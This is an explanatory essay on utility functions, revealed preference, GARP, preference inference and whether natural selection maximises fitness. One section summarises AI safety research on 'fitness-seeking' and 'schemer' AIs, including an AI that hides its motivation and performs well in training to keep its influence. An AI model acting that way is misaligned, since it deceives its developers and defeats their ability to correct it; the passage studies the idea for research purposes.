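# Utility functions of organisms, organisations and humanity: can systems shaped by selection be described as maximising a stable objective?

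## What does it mean to maximise a utility function?

A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number. A system maximises a utility function when it chooses the available option with the highest number, or the highest average number when chance plays a part. Economists use the idea to describe consumers, and biologists, philosophers and AI researchers have applied it to worms, slime moulds, firms and computer programs. Some of them mean only that a formula matches what the system did, while others mean that the system has a goal and will keep pursuing it in circumstances that nobody has yet observed. Selection adds a complication, because people easily assume that an organism wants whatever helped its ancestors to reproduce.

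### A bacterium and three claims

Suppose a bacterium is swimming in a dish with more sugar at one end. It swims in short stretches and turns in random directions, but it turns less often while the sugar concentration is rising, so it gradually drifts towards the sugary end. An observer who says that the bacterium maximises sugar could mean any of three things.

Saying that a bacterium maximises a utility function could mean that some function fits its behaviour. This is always true, because an observer can record the path the cell took and assign 1 to that path and 0 to every other. The same method works for a bacterium that swims in circles, a dead one or a stone. In this sense the claim is empty, because a function built from the behaviour afterwards can fit any behaviour.

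It could also mean that one function, fixed in advance, predicts what the bacterium will do in new situations. An observer who claims this can be wrong. If the function is the sugar concentration at the cell's position, the cell should head back when the experimenter moves the sugar to the other end of the dish. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) recounts how the philosopher Ernest Nagel used behavioural marks of this kind to try to define goal-directedness. These included the system's ability to reach its goal by different paths and from different starting points, and to get back on course after a disturbance. To exclude a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl, Nagel had to add a further condition, which Okasha finds somewhat obscure. "It seeks the lowest point" predicts the marble's movements well in an ordinary bowl but badly in a bowl with two hollows, where a marble released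 in the shallower hollow stays there. A function's predictions can therefore be more or less accurate, and they hold only over some range of situations.

Finally, the remark could mean that the bacterium internally represents the value of different options and compares these values before it moves. Evidence for this has to come at least partly from studying the cell's mechanism. The biologist Ernst Mayr was willing to say that the goal of a bacterium's movement is to reach an area of higher oxygen, but he reserved the word "purposive" for organisms with a mental representation of their goal, among which he counted humans and many other mammals and birds.

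Economists usually claim only that a system behaves *as if* it were maximising something, whatever mechanism produces the behaviour. This claim is worth testing when it implies predictions. A utility function can predict the behaviour of a system that does not compare options internally. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room at 20 degrees without weighing 20 against 19. A shopper, however, may compare every item carefully and still make choices that no single function predicts, because what she values changes with her mood and hunger.

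### Preference and ordinal utility

Accounts of utility usually start with preference. Roughly, someone prefers tea to coffee if she would choose tea when she could have either. A utility function represents her preferences if it gives tea a higher number than coffee exactly when she prefers tea, and equal numbers exactly when she is indifferent.

Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows that utility numbers may represent only an order of preference. If a person chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk, we can assign 3 to tea, 2 to coffee and 1 to milk, or equally well 100, 0 and −8. Both sets of numbers give the same order, which is all her choices have revealed. Utility that represents only this order is called *ordinal*. It can't represent whether she likes tea twice as much as coffee, or whether the step from milk to coffee is bigger than the step from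 coffee to tea. Early in the twentieth century, economists such as Vilfredo Pareto held that choices could never reveal more than an order.

### Expected utility

Ordinal utility is enough for choosing between drinks. It is not enough for choosing between gambles, where the size of the gaps matters. The *expected utility* of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each one weighted by its probability:

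EU = p₁ × u(outcome 1) + p₂ × u(outcome 2) + …

*Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* gives the example of a bet on a fair coin that pays $10 or costs $5. Suppose winning has utility 100, losing −80 and not betting 0. The bet then has expected utility ½ × 100 − ½ × 80 = 10, which is higher than the utility of not betting, so an expected-utility maximiser accepts. If losing instead has utility −120, the order of the three outcomes is the same, but the bet's expected utility falls to −10 and the maximiser declines. So if the order of the outcomes were the only real fact about their utilities, there would be no fact about which choice maximises expected utility.

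Frank Ramsey saw in 1926 that choices between gambles can supply the missing information, and John von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. If we set the tea drinker's utility at 0 for milk and 1 for tea, we can find her utility for coffee from the gamble between tea and milk that she considers exactly as good as coffee. If that gamble is a coin toss that gives tea on heads and milk on tails, coffee has utility 1/2. If it is a one-in-five chance of tea (and milk otherwise), coffee has utility 1/5. The same method gives utilities outside the range from 0 to 1. If she likes cocoa more than tea, and is indifferent between tea for certain and an even chance of cocoa or milk, cocoa has utility 2, since half of 2 is the 1 that we gave to tea.

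The zero and the unit in this procedure are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 degrees Fahrenheit and 20 degrees Celsius is 68, so "twice as hot" means nothing on either scale, but the larger of two temperature differences is the larger on both. Likewise, multiplying all the utilities by a positive constant and adding another constant does not change the ranking of gambles.

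### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The procedure can fail because a person's answers may be inconsistent. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out the conditions her preferences must meet for it to succeed. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025), a version of their proof checked line by line by a computer, lists four such conditions, or axioms. "Option" here means any outcome or any gamble over outcomes.

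- **Completeness.** Of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who cannot rank a career in music against one in medicine, and is not indifferent either, does not meet this condition.
- **Transitivity.** If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- **Continuity.** If she prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse. A person who prefers $10 to $5 and $5 to death, but would never accept the slightest risk of death to get $10 instead of $5, breaks this condition.
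- **Independence.** If A is at least as good as B, it stays so when we mix both with the same chance of some third thing. Whoever likes tea at least as much as coffee should like "tea on heads, water on tails" at least as much as "coffee on heads, water on tails".

Schwarz adds a fifth axiom, that the agent is indifferent between a single gamble and a chain of gambles with the same final probabilities. Treatments with four axioms usually build this into their definition of a gamble. Writers use the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for two different conditions, and an agent can satisfy one while violating the other. Some, including Schwarz, use it for the last condition in the list. Studies of animal and human choice usually use it for the condition that adding an option nobody chooses should not change the preference between the others.

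Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences meet the axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks all options as the agent does. They also proved that this function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

This theorem is about representing preferences. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes two ways to read expected utility theory. We can take utilities as basic and work out what an agent should prefer, or take preferences as basic and derive the utilities from them. The theorem belongs to the second reading. Given suitable preferences, a mathematician can construct a utility function, but it does not follow that the agent has that function in her head and consults it. Calling it the agent's *true* utility function adds a premise, which Schwarz lists as a separate step in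 the argument for maximising expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg dispute that step in *Rejecting Representationalism*. They argue that theorems of this kind neither tell us what an agent's degrees of belief and utilities are nor justify the rule that we should maximise expected utility. One can accept their objection without rejecting the theorem's mathematics.

The axioms also don't require preferences to stay the same over time. An agent could satisfy all of them on Monday with one utility function and on Tuesday with another. A *stable objective* is one function that fits the system's choices across different menus, times and settings without being refitted, and the theorem does not guarantee that one exists. The axioms cover every possible gamble, but an experimenter can offer only a few, and it is not obvious what offering a gamble to the bacterium would involve.

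### Fitness is a different quantity

In biology, fitness is the expected contribution of an organism or genetic type to later generations. Biologists measure it in several ways, such as by the expected number of surviving offspring or the growth rate of a type. Some measures also include effects on the reproduction of relatives.

Fitness and expected utility are easy to confuse because both are averages over chance. But utility describes how a chooser ranks outcomes, and we find it by offering choices. Fitness is a property of organisms and types, which we estimate by counting descendants. Even a dandelion seed, which chooses nothing, has a fitness. Fitness also has a true zero, when an organism leaves no descendants, so four surviving offspring are twice as many as two, whereas the zero of a utility function is arbitrary.

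Some organism might rank its options exactly by their effect on its fitness, but that would be a discovery about the organism, and there are cases that suggest otherwise. Okasha discusses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright, in which freshwater plankton move up and down in the water each day. According to Wright, experiments with artificial lamps show that the animals are keeping the light around them roughly constant. Wright believed that the behaviour benefits them by giving them a steady supply of oxygen, while Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely to be escape from predators. In a lake, the right light level coincides with the benefit, so a function that rewards that light level and a function that rewards safety would fit the plankton equally well. Under a lamp, the two no longer coincide, and the plankton respond to the light.

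### Being selected for fitness and seeking it

A bacterium is *selected for fitness* in the sense that it exists because its ancestors reproduced. A *fitness-seeking* system aims at being selected or copied, like a man who wants as many descendants as possible, keeps count of them and plans his life around the total. All organisms with an evolutionary history are selected for fitness, but showing that one of them seeks fitness takes separate evidence.

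The distinction has become important in writing about AI, where "fitness-seeker" is now a technical term for the stronger claim. The term comes from *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025). In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's actions, and training strengthens whatever computations inside the model led to high scores. Mallen and Shlegeris give the example of a circuit that makes a robot grab trash whenever trash comes into view. If grabbing trash earns reward, training strengthens the circuit, even if the circuit never aims at reward. A fitness-seeker, by contrast, aims to keep its influence over the AI's behaviour once the AI is in use, as an end in itself, or aims at something that directly leads to this, such as a high reward. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes fitness-seeking more simply, as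 a family of motivations that centre on performing well in training and evaluations.

On their account, success in training does not reveal an AI's motivation. A fitness-seeker would do well, but so would a "schemer", which performs well now to keep its influence for some other long-term goal, or a patchwork of narrow habits that together happen to earn full marks. Even two fitness-seekers can differ. Suppose the developers credibly offer high reward for some harmful action. An AI that cares only about reward takes the offer, though it knows the developers will then try to train the tendency away. An AI that wants to keep its influence refuses and hides its motivation. One would need a new situation of this kind to tell them apart, much as Wright needed the lamp.

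Researchers also differ over whether a word like "seeking" is only a tool for predicting behaviour or also a claim about what the model represents. Mallen and Shlegeris say that describing an AI's motivations is a way to model its inputs and outputs and predict its decisions, without claiming that any distinct part inside the AI corresponds to them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) calls a model reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents the grader or the reward process and its beliefs about that process guide its behaviour. OpenAI uses a similar definition on its alignment blog. To test for this, researchers make the model's beliefs about what its developer wants diverge from its beliefs about what the grader rewards, and see which of the two its behaviour follows.

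### Kacelnik's three kinds of rationality

"Rational" causes similar trouble, because economists, psychologists and biologists use it to assess different things. In 2006 the behavioural ecologist Alex Kacelnik distinguished three senses. Economic rationality (E-rationality) means choosing consistently, so that some utility function could produce the pattern of choices. Psychological rationality (PP-rationality, for psychologists and philosophers) means arriving at beliefs or decisions through sound reasoning. Biological rationality (B-rationality) means making choices that serve fitness. Being rational in one sense doesn't guarantee being rational in another, though a single agent may be rational in all three, and *The roots of rationality*, a later review, notes that such meanings need not exclude one another.

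Consistent choice does not require reasoning. Katzen, Chung and colleagues, in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, tested whether a worm with 302 neurons chooses consistently, using GARP, a condition on choices under a budget. They concluded that the worm chooses as if it were maximising utility, and added that such a result neither assumes nor shows that the animal reasons. Someone who reasons soundly may also choose inconsistently. If she chooses A over B one week and B over A the next because she learned something in between, no fixed ranking of A and B fits both choices.

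Consistent choices do not guarantee fitness either. An animal that always takes the sweeter of two liquids is consistent, but it will die if the sweeter one is poisonous. Behaviour that benefits an animal can also appear inconsistent. Gigerenzer's *Peacemaking among Inconsistent Rationalities?* describes a case from Kacelnik, Schuck-Paim and Pompilio in which animals occasionally try options that give them less energy in the short term. This sampling benefits the animals by letting them detect changes in their surroundings, but an observer who records only their choices sees apparent violations of transitivity.

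Sound reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for behaviour that increases fitness. A person can reason without error and decide to have no children, while a bacterium, which does not reason, usually increases its fitness by swimming towards sugar.

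## What must be assumed before choices reveal a utility function?

If a shopper buys tea when coffee is available at the same price, an observer may conclude that she prefers tea. Economists use the term *revealed preference* for inferring what someone prefers from what she chooses when she could have had something else. The inference depends on assumptions about the shopper that her purchases alone cannot confirm. If the observer drops all of these assumptions, some utility function will fit any purchases she could make.

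### From Samuelson to Varian

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson set out to remove utility from economics, because many economists thought that nobody could measure it. As Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, recounts, Samuelson wanted to derive the laws of consumer demand from observable conditions on choice alone. Economists now call his condition the weak axiom of revealed preference. It requires that someone who buys bundle A when she could afford B does not buy B on another day when she can afford A. (A bundle is a list of quantities, such as 2 apples and 3 oranges.)

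The weak axiom did not yield everything that the older theory implied. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker closed the gap by also ruling out longer cycles, such as revealing a preference for A over B, B over C and C over A. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases, which is all an observer ever has. Hal Varian later named Afriat's condition the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) and set out the test in a 1982 paper. Beck remarks that revealed preference theory began as an attempt to do without utility and ended as a set of tools for deriving utility functions from choices.

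### GARP and Afriat's theorem

The test needs a list of purchases and the prices at which the shopper made them. It has three steps.

1. For each purchase, work out what every other bundle on the list would have cost at that day's prices. If the shopper bought A and B would have cost no more, A is *revealed preferred* to B. If B would have cost less, A is *strictly* revealed preferred to B.
2. Join these comparisons into chains. If A is revealed preferred to B, and B to C, count A as revealed preferred to C as well.
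3. Look for cycles. The purchases violate GARP if A is revealed preferred to B, directly or through a chain, while B is strictly revealed preferred to A.

According to Afriat's theorem, a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function that rises with quantity fits them all (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*). A function fits if it gives each bundle the shopper bought at least as high a number as any other bundle she could have afforded. It is easy to prove that purchases that fit such a function satisfy GARP, because a cycle would require some bundle to have a higher utility than itself. The surprising result is that the absence of cycles is enough to guarantee that such a function exists.

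Katzen and colleagues, who applied the test to worms, explain it with a shopper who has $8 each day to spend on apples and oranges. On Monday apples cost $1 and oranges $2. On Tuesday the prices are reversed. Suppose she spends her $8 as follows.

| Bundle | Cost on Monday | Cost on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| 2 apples, 3 oranges | $8 (bought) | $7 |
| 3 apples, 2 oranges | $7 | $8 (bought) |

On Monday she could have bought 3 apples and 2 oranges for $7, with a dollar left for another apple. She bought 2 apples and 3 oranges instead, so she revealed a strict preference for the bundle with more oranges. On Tuesday she revealed the opposite strict preference. No single utility function that rises with the quantity of each fruit fits both purchases.

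If she had bought 4 apples and 2 oranges on Monday, and 2 apples and 4 oranges on Tuesday, there would be no contradiction, because each bundle would have cost $10 on the other day, more than the $8 she spent. Afriat's method builds a utility function for such data. Here the function can simply give each bundle the smaller of its Monday cost and its Tuesday cost. Anything she could afford on Monday scores at most 8, since it costs at most $8 at Monday's prices, and the bundle she bought scores exactly 8. The same holds for Tuesday.

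Other functions fit these two purchases equally well, such as the number of apples multiplied by the number of oranges. But the two functions make different predictions at new prices. If apples cost $1, oranges cost $3 and she has $12, the function built from the costs predicts 12 apples and no oranges, while the product predicts 6 apples and 2 oranges. Satisfying GARP shows that at least one function fits the past choices, but it doesn't show which of the fitting functions will predict the next choice.

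Joining comparisons into chains matters only when there are at least three goods. With two, as Katzen and colleagues note, an indirect contradiction never occurs without a direct one. Suppose a shopper has $2 a day and buys one piece of fruit:

| Day | Apple | Orange | Pear | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $2 | $1 | $3 | an apple |
| Tuesday | $3 | $2 | $1 | an orange |
| Wednesday | $1 | $3 | $2 | a pear |

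Her choices on the three days reveal that she prefers an apple to an orange, an orange to a pear and a pear to an apple. Any two of these preferences are consistent, but all three together are not.

### How bad is a violation?

Shoppers in real data often violate GARP, and a single slip in fifty purchases counts as a violation just as fifty slips do. Afriat therefore proposed an efficiency index between 0 and 1. To compute it, the observer sets a level, such as 0.9, and counts a bundle as a rejected alternative only if it would have cost at most that fraction of what the shopper spent, here 90 percent. Lower levels leave fewer comparisons, and the index is the highest level at which the contradictions disappear.

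The shopper with $8 rejected a $7 bundle on each day. At a level of 0.9 the limit is $7.20, so both comparisons count and still contradict each other. At 7/8 the limit is exactly $7, so neither rejected bundle is strictly cheaper than the limit and the contradiction disappears. Her index is therefore 7/8, or 0.875. Some utility function fits her purchases if we allow that she may have overlooked a better bundle costing between $7 and $8.

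People often read the index as a measure of wasted money, which in this case would be up to an eighth of the budget. Dziewulski and colleagues mention another reading, in which the shopper cannot tell similar bundles apart. The index is the same under both readings, so it measures the size of an inconsistency without identifying the cause. An index of 0.875 is also further from perfect than it looks, because the lowest she could have scored is 0.5. She would have scored that by buying 4 oranges on Monday and 4 apples on Tuesday, since each bundle costs $4 on the other day.

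### Power

Passing the test means little if almost anyone would pass it. The *power* of a test is the chance that a random chooser fails it. Suppose that the fruit can be cut into pieces and that the chooser spends the whole $8 each day, picking at random among the possible combinations. Her choices contradict each other only if she could have afforded Monday's bundle on Tuesday and Tuesday's bundle on Monday. Monday's bundle is affordable on Tuesday only if it contains at most 2⅔ apples, out of a possible 8, which has a chance of one in three. The chance for Tuesday's bundle is also one in three. The test's power is therefore 1/9, or about 11 percent, so a chooser with no preferences passes eight times out of nine.

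If the prices had stayed the same and only the budget had grown, the power would be zero. The smaller bundle would be affordable on both days and the larger one on only one, so no contradiction could arise. Katzen and colleagues therefore include crossing budgets among the requirements for a GARP experiment. Adding more budgets also raises the power. Someone who chose at random on ten separate pairs of days like this one, each with its own two goods, would have about a 69 percent chance of contradicting herself at least once. A high score on a GARP test is therefore evidence of consistency only when compared with the scores of random choosers on the same budgets.

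### Four assumptions about the chooser

The test assumes that more is better. Without this assumption, as Dziewulski and colleagues point out, a constant utility function fits every list of purchases. The shopper with $8 may not care how many apples or oranges she gets, in which case no purchase is a mistake. The test can also go wrong when goods are sold only in whole units. If a leftover dollar cannot buy anything she wants, the observer can infer less from her passing up a bundle that was a dollar cheaper, and even a perfect maximiser may violate GARP.

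When people choose things other than groceries, the observer can replace "more is better" with another ordering. The more the observer assumes about preferences, the more behaviour counts as evidence against maximisation. Suppose a ticket paying $10 if a fair coin lands heads costs $2, and a ticket paying $10 on tails costs $1. A gambler with $2 buys one heads ticket, although two tails tickets would have given her the same chance of winning $20 instead of $10. A single purchase can never violate ordinary GARP, and a utility function that values money more when the coin lands heads fits this one. But if we assume she prefers the larger of two equally likely prizes, whichever side of the coin pays, no utility function with that preference fits her purchase.

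The test also assumes that tastes stay fixed. If the shopper went off oranges on Monday night, she could have chosen what she liked best on both days and still violate GARP. If tastes were allowed to change before every choice, an observer could fit any sequence of purchases by giving each one its own utility function. GARP therefore tests jointly whether the shopper maximises a utility function and whether that function stays the same. This matters for animals whose preferences depend on experience. According to Katzen and colleagues, worms learn which bacteria they prefer by eating them, so an experimenter who tested them while they were still learning could mistake a change of taste for inconsistency.

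Next, the observer must describe the options as the chooser sees them. Beck discusses an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which someone drinks coffee one day because she prefers the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. She has reversed her preference if the options are described as "coffee" and "tea", but not if they are described as "coffee on a quiet day", "tea before a meeting" and so on.

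Finally, the observer must know what the chooser believes. In another of Thoma's examples, Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi paste because she thinks it is avocado cream. An observer who concludes that she likes eating wasabi by the spoonful will predict her later choices badly. Her choice came from both a preference and a belief, and a different preference combined with a different belief could have led to the same choice.

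### Can choices be inconsistent in themselves?

In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1993) argued that nobody can determine whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. In his essay *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, he named the axioms of Samuelson and Houthakker among the consistency conditions he had in mind. He accepted that there are practical reasons for using such conditions, but thought that justifying or interpreting them must involve something external to the choices.

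A familiar example is a polite dinner guest who takes nothing when one apple is left in the bowl, but takes one when there are two. This breaks the condition that adding an option she doesn't choose, here the second apple, should not change her preference between the others. Both choices make sense if she wants an apple but doesn't want to take the last one, whereas leaving the single apple was a mistake if all she wanted was fruit. An observer who sees only her choices cannot tell whether she made a mistake.

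One reply is to put the norm into the theory. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, define rationalisability conditional on norms. If the guest follows a rule against taking the last apple, leaving it does not show that she prefers nothing to an apple. The observer looks instead for a preference that fits her choices among the options the rule allows. This repairs the formal theory, but the observer still has to find out what the rule is, which was Sen's point.

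Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, grants that economists must refer to the chooser's mind, but only when they describe the options. Preferences can still be just patterns in behaviour. On her account, a good description should agree with what the chooser believes about her possible actions and their consequences, as long as those beliefs are consistent with one another. It should also include any feature she perceives that would change her choice. Taking the last apple and taking one of two are then different options, so the guest has not reversed any preference.

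Beck objects to the condition about features that would change the choice. The obvious reason to count exactly those features is that they are the ones the chooser's motives respond to. An observer who looks for them is then studying the chooser's motives, so Thoma has not kept motives out of the theory.

This reflects a disagreement about what preferences are. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, hold that preferences are real states of the chooser, which we cannot observe directly but may infer, as physicists infer electrons. Critics of the view that preferences are only patterns of choice add that it would make "she chose tea because she prefers tea" mean that she chose tea because she chose tea. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that this complaint rests on a mistaken view of explanation. She recommends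 a view on which we can explain many separate facts by showing that they fit a single pattern, without naming a cause.

Beck gives a case that shows why the disagreement matters for prediction. Suppose an observer sees the coffee drinker only on days without meetings. A function that always ranks coffee above tea fits every recorded choice, but it is wrong about what produces her choices and will wrongly predict what she drinks on the morning of the next meeting. Someone who sees preferences as patterns can fairly answer that the pattern includes what she would do on mornings that nobody has observed. But then the recorded choices are not enough to determine what she prefers.

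### When a utility function is empty

Describing the options in more detail makes the choices of the coffee drinker and the polite guest consistent, but it can do the same for anyone's choices. If the options are described differently for every choice, for example as "an orange at four minutes past nine on Tuesday", no two choices involve the same options, so none can contradict another.

Daniel Dewey made the general form of this argument for AI agents in *Learning what to value* (2011). We can think of an agent as a rule that maps its past actions and observations to its next action. For any such rule, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to each complete history in which every action is the one the rule prescribes, and 0 to every other history. An agent that maximises this function behaves exactly as the original agent does. Every agent is therefore a utility maximiser of this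 kind, and Dewey concluded that no pattern of behaviour is characteristic of such maximisers.

The argument is correct, but Dewey's function is as useless for prediction as the function that assigned 1 to the path a bacterium happened to take.

To give the claim content, an observer has to exclude both a function that is indifferent to everything and a function tailored to each situation. Requiring that more is better excludes only the indifferent one. For example, a function that depends on the day's prices could rank each bundle by how much it costs that day. This function rises with quantity, and every shopper who spends her whole budget maximises it, including the one who contradicted herself over apples and oranges. The table shows how restrictions on what the function may depend on work together with conditions on its shape.

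| What the function may depend on | Required ordering | What would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The whole history, including the system's own actions | None | Nothing |
| Quantities of each good | None | Nothing, since a constant function fits |
| Quantities and the day's prices | More is better | Nothing, if the shopper spends her whole budget |
| Quantities of each good | More is better | Any violation of GARP |
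| Amounts of money and their probabilities | An equal chance of more money is better | A single purchase, such as the heads ticket |

Dziewulski and colleagues describe a version of GARP for almost any set of options and any ordering that the observer fixes in advance. The ordering need not concern quantities of goods. It could, for example, be a preference for receiving larger sums earlier.

No formula determines these restrictions. If the observer describes the options too coarsely, the polite guest's choices will look inconsistent, but if she describes them too finely, no choices ever will. She needs an independent reason to think that a feature matters to the system, and she has to settle on a description before she sees the choices that will test the utility function.

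### Goals and mistakes

Even a test with sensible restrictions assumes that the chooser gets what she ranks highest. But people forget things, plan badly and give in to habits. Could an observer work out someone's goals and her mistakes at the same time?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an agent's preferences cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. They describe an agent by a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which contains all the agent's skill and biases and turns the reward function into behaviour. Even if an observer knows what the agent would do in every situation, every reward function is compatible with that behaviour, because some planner would turn it into exactly that behaviour.

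Suppose Ann always takes tea rather than coffee. She might want tea and be a perfect maximiser of a utility function U that gives tea 1 and coffee 0. She might equally want coffee and be a perfect minimiser of her utility function, −U, which gives tea −1 and coffee 0. Both accounts fit every choice Ann will ever make, so her choices alone can't show whether a friend who wants to please her should bring tea or coffee.

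Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By that measure, the idea that Ann gets it wrong every time is about as simple as the idea that she gets it right every time, though most people would dismiss it as needlessly complicated. Turning a perfect maximiser into a perfect minimiser means reversing both the planner and the reward function, which takes little more than two minus signs.

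The simplest accounts are even stranger. In one, the agent values nothing and her planner produces her actual behaviour regardless of reward. In another, she takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, much as in Dewey's construction. Either account can be written as a program barely longer than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. No account can be much shorter than that program, because any account that reproduces the behaviour can be used to compute it.

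A realistic account of a person, on the other hand, has to specify how strong each of her biases is. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include the size of this effect and explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. These details make the program longer, so a preference for simplicity favours the empty accounts over the realistic one.

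This last step is less secure than the rest because nobody has a formal definition of a realistic account, so Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture. Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the realistic account is very short, but only if they already knew which account was realistic. The result about minus signs doesn't require a definition of a realistic account, only a language in which it is easy to reverse a planner and a reward function.

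Revealed preference avoids the problem by assuming that the planner is a perfect maximiser. Even perfectly consistent choices cannot justify that assumption, because a shopper with an efficiency index of 1 perfectly maximises some function and also perfectly minimises its negative.

People nevertheless judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. The research question is then which assumptions are enough to infer goals from choices. Machine learning researchers commonly assume that people choose better options more often and that their errors are random. This works well on many data sets, but it fails when someone makes the same error repeatedly. If a man means to leave every party by ten and always stays until one, a program based on this assumption will treat his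 repeated error as a preference for staying late.

Some researchers have therefore assumed particular biases, such as short-sighted planning or an excessive preference for immediate rewards, and estimated the biases and preferences together. One paper, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a promising first try, starts with a model of a planner that makes random errors, then adjusts the model to fit systematic ones. In economics, *Semi-Parametric Approach to Behavioral Biases* (Seror, 2024) uses models of inattention, the pull of salient features and distorted perception to filter biases out of choice data before fitting a utility function, and applies the method to choices under risk and scanner data on consumer purchases. These methods are consistent with the impossibility result because each adds an assumption about the mistakes people make. If that assumption is wrong, the estimated preferences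 may be wrong too, even when the model fits the choices well.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue against relying on evolution for a less arbitrary assumption. The idea is that a bias might be a good use of limited brainpower in the environment where our ancestors lived, so we could infer people's goals from what their habits would have achieved there. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this extremely difficult in practice. It would also require human goals to be roughly the same as the goals of evolution, which they say is certainly not the case.

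## Does natural selection maximise anything?

The claim that natural selection maximises something could mean that selection raises some quantity in a population, such as average fitness, until it can rise no further. It could also mean that organisms evolve to behave as if each were maximising some quantity of its own. Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, describes a disagreement between ecologists and population geneticists over these claims. Ecologists commonly assume that selection leads individuals to maximise their fitness, and use this assumption to predict behaviour. Most population geneticists, who study how the frequencies of genes change, doubt that the assumption can be justified.

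### The adaptive landscape

In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright pictured evolution as a climb. On the usual reading, each point on the ground stands for a population with particular gene frequencies, and the height of the ground is the population's mean fitness. Selection pushes the population uphill until it reaches a peak. It may get stuck on a low peak, because every route to a higher one starts by going down. Pigliucci points out in *Landscapes, Surfaces, and Morphospaces* that in some of Wright's original diagrams, each point stands for an individual's combination of genes instead.

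Selection raises a population's mean fitness to a peak when a single gene affects survival, mating is random, and the fitness of each genotype does not depend on how common it is. The standard model of sickle-cell anaemia meets these conditions. In regions with malaria, people with one copy of the sickle variant resist malaria, people with two copies have anaemia, and people with none are vulnerable to malaria. Suppose their fitnesses are 1, 0.2 and 0.9. Selection then brings the sickle variant to one ninth of all copies of the gene, where mean fitness is about 0.91, the highest value possible under random mating. Selection therefore maximises the population's mean fitness in this model but not the fitness of each organism, since only about 20 percent of people have the fittest genotype.

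With more than one gene, even the claim about populations can fail. Suppose one gene comes in versions A and a, another in versions B and b, and organisms thrive only with a matching pair, AB or ab. Each organism has one copy of each gene, and half the population is AB and half ab. If they mate at random, half of the matings are between AB and ab, and half of the offspring from those matings are mismatched, which makes a quarter of the next generation mismatched. If a mismatch halves fitness, mean fitness drops from 1 to 0.875. Selection removes some mismatched organisms in every generation, but mating keeps producing more as long as both matching pairs survive.

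In 1964 the statistician Patrick Moran published a model with two interacting genes in which mean fitness declines over time and the population settles far from any peak. Birch explains that selection depends on whether the current carriers of a gene do better than others, but the fitness of their offspring also depends on how mating reshuffles the genes. Osinga and Marshall (2015), in *Adaptive topographies and equilibrium selection in an evolutionary game*, state more generally that there is no landscape on which populations always settle at the highest mean fitness for a trait, regardless of the genes underlying it.

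### A case where selection lowers mean fitness

Mean fitness can also fall without any mixing of genes. Suppose organisms reproduce by copying themselves, and each inherits one of two behaviours, cooperating or defecting. Each meets one random partner, and their behaviours determine how many offspring each has. Two cooperators have 3 offspring each, and two defectors have 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector has 5 and the cooperator has none.

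If the share of cooperators is p, a cooperator has 3p offspring on average and a defector has 4p + 1. Defectors always have more, so they spread. But the mean number of offspring across the population, 1 + 3p − p², falls as cooperators become rarer.

| Generation | Cooperators | Cooperator's fitness | Defector's fitness | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.50 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 33% | 1.00 | 2.33 | 1.89 |
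| 2 | 18% | 0.53 | 1.71 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 6% | 0.19 | 1.25 | 1.18 |

In a population that starts with almost all cooperators, selection alone would lower the mean payoff from nearly 3 to 1, the lowest possible for any mixture of the two types.

Once everyone defects, however, no organism can do better by changing its own behaviour alone, because a lone cooperator would get 0 instead of 1. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. Each organism could therefore be said to maximise its fitness given what the others do, although selection has brought the population's fitness to its minimum.

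### Fisher's fundamental theorem

In 1930 the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection and compared it to the second law of thermodynamics. According to the theorem, fitness increases at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. Since a variance can't be negative, most readers, including Wright, took Fisher to mean that the mean fitness of a population never falls. On that reading, the cooperators and defectors would be a counterexample. But Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, showed that Fisher was describing only part of the change in mean fitness.

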